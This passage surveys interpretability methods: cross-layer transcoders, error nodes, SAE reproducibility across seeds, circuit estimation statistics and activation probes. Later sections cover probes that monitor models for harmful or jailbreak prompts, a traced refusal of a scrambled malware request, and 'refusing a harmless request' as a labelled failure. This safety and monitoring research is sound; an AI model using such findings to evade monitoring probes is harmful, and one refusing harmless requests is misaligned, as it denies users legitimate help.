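To follow a computation from the prompt to the output, researchers need to replace many MLPs together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aⱼ is the list of latent weights at layer j, the prediction for layer i is

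ŷᵢ = D₁ᵢa₁ + D₂ᵢa₂ + … + Dᵢᵢaᵢ,

where Dⱼᵢ contains the directions that latents at layer j write to layer i. The replacement model substitutes these predictions for all the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers, which move information between tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest ones had these errors:

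| Language model | Latents | Average active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

These errors are hard to divide into approximation and estimation error because Ameisen and colleagues lengthened training as they added latents. The 18-layer run used about 3 billion tokens, so the average latent was active about 26,000 times. That is similar to the 39,000 times in the SAE experiments of Koriagin and colleagues, where more unique data hardly improved reconstruction. A shortage of data is therefore probably not the main problem for common latents, but it could be for rare ones.

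The 18-layer replacement model with the largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the paper's own tasks. The language models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so these figures don't show that transcoders have improved.

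### Error nodes

Because a replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed. They then add the difference between the true and predicted outputs of each MLP to the predicted output. This guarantees that the corrected model matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

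The corrections appear as error nodes in an attribution graph, which traces how the prompt's tokens and the active latents contribute to one another and to the output. An error node sends contributions to later nodes but receives none, because nothing in the graph explains where it came from. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on such nodes:

- **Completeness** is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
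- **Replacement** is the share of influence, along paths from the prompt to the output, that passes through no error nodes.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. A set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. On average over many prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than adding latents did.

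The large difference in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. If a share c of every node's input avoids error nodes, a share of about cⁿ avoids them over a path of n steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. These lengths give 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the two replacement scores. The cross-layer transcoder explains each step only slightly better, but its explanations have fewer steps. These figures don't show whether the original model also takes fewer steps.

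Error nodes can hide the most important part of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Such text is rare in training data, so this error reflects distribution shift as well as a limited dictionary.

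*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) had earlier included error nodes in circuits made of SAE latents. Removing the errors of SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, severely disrupted the models' subject–verb agreement. Removing the errors for MLP and attention outputs did less damage. This is encouraging for transcoders, which replace only what an MLP adds to the residual stream.

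In preliminary work on the same task, *what is the functional role of sae errors* suggests that the errors may also hold intermediate results that a model spreads over several layers. Replacing the error nodes with those from a sentence of the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb form, so these errors contained information about the sentence.

Neither score penalises a graph for leaving attention unexplained. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show why the model attended to that letter, even though the model chose its answer by attending to it.

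### How errors build up across layers

Without corrections, an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Suppose that each transcoder adds an error of size r and that each layer multiplies the error it receives by g. After 17 layers, the total can reach

r(1 + g + g² + … + g¹⁶),

which is about 8r if g is 0.9, 17r if g is 1 and 41r if g is 1.1. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so these are upper limits. There is a second cause of growth, since Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders only on activations from the original model. In the full replacement model, the later encoders receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so r itself may increase from layer to layer.

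*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in vision models. Accuracy stayed near the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. This happened with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Accumulated error may not be the only cause, because the early layers also seemed harder to replace.

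Correcting a local replacement model's errors on one prompt doesn't stop errors from building up when its activations are changed. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to activations in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even perfect scaling would leave an error of 0.36 at that similarity, so the mismatch was almost entirely in direction. After several layers, the sizes of the effects could also be badly wrong, perhaps because the local model holds the normalisation factors fixed.

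Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their responses were slightly less faithful to the original model in direction and also less faithful in size. Attribution graphs still made useful predictions over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

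Reconstruction error measures whether a transcoder gives the right outputs on its training distribution. A causal explanation has to predict how the output would respond if part of the input changed, and reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the transcoder gets that response right.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem by training a transcoder on a computation that takes the absolute value of each entry in a list. By default, the transcoder learns the correct pair of latents for every entry. But when about 5 per cent of the training data consisted of repeats of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), it learned a latent that responds to p as a whole, although the original computation treats every entry separately. This latent lowers the sparsity penalty because it replaces three active latents with one.

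For example, a latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three entries gives exactly the right output for p. If the third entry falls to 0.5, the correct output is (1, 1, 0.5), but this latent alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It wrongly makes each output depend on all three inputs, yet all three parts of the error are zero at p. More data wouldn't remove the latent if p stayed equally common. Real training text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences.

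The two mechanisms have different Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes per small change in each input. At p, the correct Jacobian for the three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the false latent's Jacobian has ones everywhere. Treated as lists of numbers, the two have a cosine similarity of 0.58.

Olah therefore adds a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. The penalty takes little compute because it compares the Jacobians' effects on random vectors. In the toy model, it removed the false latent but left some of the others slightly misaligned. Olah presents these results as preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, because superposition probably adds interference to it that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

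*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a Jacobian similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder and an MLP in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of this similarity came from latents that each closely copied a single hidden neuron in the MLP. The remaining latents alone had a similarity of only about 0.05. Some of them detect specific concepts, such as two-word phrases, that single neurons don't isolate, but it is unclear whether the MLP uses those concepts.

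Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the MLP from its most active neurons and a trained linear map. It had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders but changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. Training the map partly on KL divergence may have given this replacement an advantage. Still, some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

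Their most direct evidence that error doesn't determine mechanism comes from changing the transcoder's starting weights. With random starting weights, 11 per cent of the latents' encoder directions ended up similar to a neuron's. When training started from the neurons' own directions, 92 per cent did, and the transcoder converged to the same loss.

### Shortcuts across layers

Per-layer transcoders have some protection against false mechanisms because each must reproduce the result of a single layer. As Olah points out, the replacement can therefore diverge from the original by only one step at a time. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder, however, can write to many layers and skip the steps between them.

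Suppose a network has four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether exactly one of a and b is true, and whether exactly one of c and d is true. Its second layer computes whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder could instead have 16 latents in the first layer, one for each combination of inputs, each writing the correct outputs of both layers. Only one latent would be active at a time, with none in the second layer, and the reconstruction would be perfect. But the graph would connect the inputs directly to the answer, omitting the two intermediate conditions that the network's second layer uses.

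*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds shortcuts of this kind in a Boolean toy model and argues that common sparsity penalties encourage them. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's output vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of 2, whereas four separate latents have a total length of 4. Making an active latent write to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new latent there.

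Evidence of transcoder error in real language models is only indirect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports cases where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but nobody knows the true mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues describe such a difference for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activate each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange, and they acknowledge that the omission is unfaithful if the exchange also happens in the original model. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that wrote more to later layers were less similar to any neuron, though they call this result preliminary.

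In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each of the network's own weight matrices into many simple parts instead of training a substitute. They train the parts so that any combination of those not needed for an input can be removed without changing the output. The training searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, which tests the mechanism more severely than reconstruction does. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with standard training. Bushnaq and colleagues have yet to show that it works on models the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

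## Repeated runs: how results change with the seed and the sample

Training the same kind of SAE twice on the same layer can produce different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights and uses only a sample of text. Repeating the training shows how much of a result is due to chance, even when the true features are unknown.

Let v be the direction that a run learns for some feature, a the true direction, and m the average of v over all possible seeds and samples. Then

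average of ‖v − a‖² = ‖m − a‖² + average of ‖v − m‖².

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The average squared distance between two independent runs is exactly twice the variance, so comparing runs gives an estimate of the variance but not of the bias, which is the same in every run and cancels in the difference between them. In the earlier border collie example, runs that reached the lowest loss would all be wrong even though they agreed perfectly.

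If approximation, estimation and inference error are measured by feature recovery, the variance between runs is part of estimation error, which includes optimisation error. A new seed with the same data changes only where the optimiser starts, while a new sample can also change which dictionary fits the data best. Most studies of SAEs change only the seed, so they measure only part of the variance.

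### SAEs that differ only in the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

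By this standard, the SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. This share fell as seeds were added, but the decline was levelling off.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. Each run therefore probably misses some features that another run finds.

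Overlap between SAEs fell as dictionaries got wider and as k increased, and rose with longer training. The drop with width doesn't rule out that two SAEs contain different parts of one fixed list of features. In that case wider dictionaries should overlap more, because they cover more of the list, but they also contain rarer features, which have fewer examples to determine their directions.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. Studies that compare those SAEs across layers and widths, such as *The Geometric Wall*, therefore cannot measure how much their results depend on the seed.

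### Stable and unstable latents

Researchers can estimate how often each latent reappears by training with many more seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. This test does not use the encoder, so its results are not directly comparable with the 42 per cent above. The table compares several kinds of SAE on the same layer.

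| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty made latents more repeatable but reconstruction worse. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were among the most consistent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired directions. One possible reason for the disagreement is that they tuned each kind of SAE for consistency. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, suggest that the studies' SAEs may also have differed in how many latents never activate. Such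 latents are unlikely to match between runs, so they lower the average.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 contributed little to reconstruction. Removing stable latents raised the reconstruction error much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly corrects for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

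However, their directions lay mostly in a part of the activation space that was similar from run to run, even though the individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This fits the earlier theory that several sets of directions can reconstruct the same plane equally well.

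### What more data changes

Longer training at first reduced the share of unstable latents in GPT-2, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent with 10 billion tokens. More data should help most with rare features. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, paired latents that were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active ones. Training used 500 million tokens, so the rarest latents had at most about 1,200 examples each.

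*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2 to 17 to 29 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction takes much less data than repeatable latents.

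Part of this rise may reflect better optimisation. The paper reports a fixed number of training steps, but also that each activation was used only once, which would give the smaller data sets fewer steps at the same batch size. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. Agreement between independent runs could therefore be lower than these figures.

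Their theorem explains why more data alone may not be enough for two SAEs to learn the same latents. The two converge as the data grow if they share an objective, training gets close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

### Attempts to make runs agree

Archetypal SAEs restrict each dictionary direction to a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the data. Their developers reported much better agreement between runs. But Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs started from identical dictionaries, so they agreed completely before training.

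When archetypal SAEs started from random dictionaries, the average cosine distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in another run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it fell to 0.17. An ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres also agreed better between runs than the archetypal version. The agreement therefore came from the shared starting point, and the archetypal restriction slowed convergence.

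A weight penalty seems to help, but mainly by shrinking the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised the squared weights of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that stayed in use, the fraction shared across runs rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. At k = 40, however, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents stayed in use, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the rise in the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features.

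Other methods change the encoder. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This ties the direction a latent detects to the direction it writes, and it improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B. Nelson and colleagues found that allowing negative weights made the codes more repeatable on Pythia-160M. With 40 active latents per input, two TopK runs shared about 23, while two runs with negative weights allowed shared about 31, though their reconstruction was slightly worse.

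Researchers can also combine runs that disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But selecting latents that recur across runs also keeps any error that all the runs share.

### Circuits as estimates

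A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that accounts for some behaviour. The attribution graphs built with transcoders each describe one prompt, but researchers often want a single circuit for a whole task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as estimating a population average. For a connection e, the quantity of interest is

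μₑ = average of S(e, x, x′) over all relevant pairs of inputs.

S is the change in the model's output on x when researchers replace the signal along connection e with the signal e carries on a contrasting input x′. They average S over a sample of these input pairs and keep the connections with the highest averages.

When Méloux and colleagues computed each connection's score exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over inputs reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. But a tiny change in score can still move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

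To see how much circuits change with the sample, they used the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the original one with replacement. They did this 100 times for each of three tasks and three language models, using a refinement of EAP called EAP-IG. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56, meaning that 56 per cent of the connections found in at least one of the circuits were in both. Two circuits of equal size with this index share 72 per cent of their connections. The average index was 0.79 for newly generated data sets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the tasks.

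Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. Two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, and their reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. The circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs. One version summed the scores across inputs and the other took their median, and the two also differed in how they replaced the signals. They were therefore estimating different quantities, so more data would not make them agree.

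### Resampling, rephrasing and single inputs

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation in circuits. One is resampling variance, which comes from drawing new prompts of the same form. The paper's new method, CEAP, reduces this variance by scoring connections more accurately.

EAP-IG and CEAP move the input from x′ to x in small steps. EAP-IG multiplies a signal's total change by the average gradient, whereas CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results. Suppose there are two steps, with gradients of 1 and 0, and a signal changes by 1 in the first step only. Its effect on the output is 1, which is CEAP's score, but EAP-IG gives 0.5. If the signal changes in the second step instead, its effect and its CEAP score are both 0, but EAP-IG still gives 0.5.

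Wu and colleagues tested four language models on the three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each test. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Larger samples should also reduce resampling variance.

Results also vary when prompts are rephrased, but this variance seems to come from the model rather than from an error in the method. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each prompt separately in a subject–verb agreement task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. This suggests that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings.

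They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task has countless possible templates. That doesn't quite follow, because many templates may share a circuit, as they did within each of the two groups. But a circuit found on some templates may well fail on others.

Sample-wise variance concerns how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on single inputs. The usual score is

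unfaithfulness = |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|,

where Q is the change in output between the contrasting inputs. If Q is 0.50 for the model and 0.45 for the circuit, the score is 0.1. If the values are 0.01 and 0.06, the gap is the same size but the score is 5. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores, some as high as 20, usually came from inputs on which the model's own response was close to zero. They therefore consider this variation largely benign. It is not purely an artefact of division, however, because weak responses were also spread more evenly over connections, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of them. More data would estimate this spread more precisely but not reduce it.

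The number of prompts can also give a misleading idea of precision. Suppose that a connection's average score varies between templates with variance τ², and that scores vary between prompts from the same template with variance σ². With n prompts divided equally among m randomly chosen templates, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/m + σ²/n.

If the variance between templates (τ²) and the variance between prompts within a template (σ²) are both 1, the average over 1,000 prompts from five templates has a variance of 0.201. Using 10,000 prompts from the same templates lowers it only to 0.2001, but spreading the original 1,000 over ten templates lowers it to 0.101. Even a precise average can mislead. If the model uses one circuit for half the templates and another for the rest, the averaged circuit may mix the two.

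### What to report

A study of an SAE should report how many seeds it used and whether each seed changed the starting weights, the order of the data or the sample. It should also report how far apart the dictionaries were before training. Song and colleagues recommend routinely reporting consistency scores, preferably broken down by how often latents are active, since a good average can hide poor agreement on rarely active ones.

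Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. The same samples can also be used to estimate an interval for each connection's score and how often the connection enters the circuit. If the claim extends to new phrasings, the bootstrap should resample whole templates, because resampling prompts within a fixed set of templates leaves out the τ²/m term.

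These intervals mean little without a stated target population. For an SAE, this is the distribution of text and the layer from which the activations come. For a circuit, it is the set of templates and the kind of contrasting input. Méloux and colleagues created contrasting inputs by adding noise to the original ones, and the circuit changed with the amount of noise because each amount defines a different average to estimate.

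## Tests of probes on labelled data

Labels let researchers measure a tool's error on a named concept directly. If experts have marked some texts as harmful and others as harmless, researchers can count a probe's mistakes on texts outside its training set, without knowing any of the network's true features. They can also retrain the probe on different numbers of examples and plot its error as a learning curve. Since more examples reduce only estimation error, the error level where the curve flattens gives a first estimate of approximation error.

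Most of the studies below score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positive examples when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but at a threshold with a 1 per cent false alarm rate it detected only 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases.

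### What learning curves show

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports typical learning curves for probes trained on up to 900 labelled examples. Mean AUROC over six language models was 0.854 with 90 examples, 0.908 with 225, 0.921 with 450 and 0.936 with 900. The models' activations have more than 900 dimensions, so the probes depended on regularisation, but AUROC hardly changed for ridge penalties between 10 and 10,000.

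The limits of these curves are harder to estimate. If the remaining estimation error shrinks as 1/n, as it eventually does for least squares, the last doubling of the training set implies a limit of about 0.95. If it shrinks as 1/√n, which fits the smaller training sets better, the limit is about 0.97. The shortfall from a perfect score is 0.05 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so the estimate of approximation error depends heavily on the assumed rate.

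Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, fits a formula to each curve:

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−r)).

A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the final level, and r sets the steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed for half of the total gain. The probes were trained on Gemma-3-27B-IT, using between 10 and 590 conversations written by other language models. The median half-gain size was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations, 22 for detecting harmful replies and 164 for detecting replies that follow the user's instructions.

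The test data for instruction-following covered six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless request or answering from an old document after the user had supplied a new one. When the training examples were all of the kind in the test, the half-gain size for instruction-following was similar to that for the other two concepts (about 11, compared with 7). But probes trained on one kind of case generalised less well to the other kinds for instruction-following, with an AUROC of 0.80, than for high-stakes situations, with 0.98. Estimation error therefore depends on how many separate things a label covers, as well as on the number of dimensions. The half-gain sizes are rough, because the uncertainty in m spans more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves.

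The ranking of probes can also change with the amount of training data. McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe that averages its readings over all tokens with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The averaging probe did best with little training data, but the more flexible attention probe did best with more, which is the usual trade-off between estimation and approximation error.

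### The older dispute over capacity

The same trade-off caused a dispute in 2019 and 2020 about what a probe's accuracy proves. A powerful probe may learn a task by itself, even if the network doesn't represent the concept in any useful form.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict such labels only by memorising them, so they subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. The resulting score favours small probes. But a probe too small to memorise the labels may also be too small to read a concept that the network stores non-linearly, so reducing estimation error this way can increase approximation error.

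Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without compression, trains a probe on it, uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and repeats. The total number of bits corresponds to the area under a learning curve. A flexible probe that learns slowly needs many bits for the early blocks, and a probe that is too simple continues to need extra bits through the last block.

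Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fixed a family V of permitted readers and defined the usable information in X about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest prediction loss that any reader in V can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss with X. The choice of V makes the approximation error explicit, but usable information is harder to estimate from a finite sample when V is larger.

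Researchers still run control tasks, as *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) does for probes that identify a text's genre. But earlier researchers used probes to study what a layer encodes, while many now want probes that detect something in new inputs. They therefore test probes on data from other sources and compare them with strong competing methods. A probe that had only memorised its training words would do badly on such tests. Good results still don't prove that the network uses the concept.

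### SAE probes against ordinary probes

An SAE probe is a classifier that takes an SAE's latents as input instead of the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and basketball players' names. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using only the last token of each text.

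Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The competing methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the raw activations.

In practice, a researcher would try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options, then compared the test scores of the selected methods. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score because it adds another chance to pick a method that did well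 on the validation data by chance.

They expected SAE probes to do better under harder conditions:

| Condition | Range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
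| Shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On shifted texts, they often did worse than logistic regression. The results for scarce data, imbalance and noise were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes that read several tokens. On 60 of the datasets, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. That share fell to 8.7 per cent when they added an attention probe trained on the raw activations. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

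### Why a dictionary did not help when labels were few

The main argument for SAE probes is that they should reduce estimation error. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights to learn. If a dictionary already has a latent for the concept, an SAE probe needs only one weight and a threshold. The advantage should be greatest with few labels and vanish once there are enough to learn all the weights of the raw-activation probe.

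But finding the right latents also takes labels. There are about 2²²⁸ ways to choose 16 latents from a dictionary of 131,072, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. If all sets of 16 were equally plausible, identifying the right one would take at least 228 labels. The minimum for a single latent is only 17, so the case for SAE probes is much stronger when a single latent matches the concept.

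Ordinary probes also need fewer labels than their number of weights suggests. In Checkervarty's experiments, a probe achieved half of its total gain with 7 to 17 examples like those in the test. Regularisation had already removed much of the estimation error that a dictionary was supposed to remove.

Restricting a probe to a few latents also adds approximation error if the dictionary divides concepts differently from the labels. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed latents that a language model judged irrelevant to the task. On two datasets this raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant latents that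 did not generalise.

A small probe had one advantage, on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 25 per cent of the dataset's labels differed from the majority vote of three language models. On the disputed sentences, a probe on a single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, and ordinary logistic regression was much worse than both. The single-latent probe was too inflexible to learn the wrong labels. All three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single-latent probe must have done worse on the other sentences.

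Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of the network's true features might help a probe only slightly. Their results are therefore better evidence of how useful current SAEs are for classification than of how many true features the SAEs have found.

### Google DeepMind's decision

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the results of their own test as part of the reason. Probes had to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on new prompts of the same kinds, then on 3,850 prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

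An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on shifted ones. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but did distinctly worse on shifted ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which avoids having to choose latents. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted ones, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that the probes needed mainly on shifted prompts.

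The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the best possible SAE probe could only have tied with it. The test could therefore show that SAEs lose something, but not that they have an advantage. Smith and colleagues say that their probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cite the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and others' negative findings on steering models and removing knowledge from them. They suspect that the field has over-invested in SAEs, but they don't consider SAEs useless or rule out returning to them.

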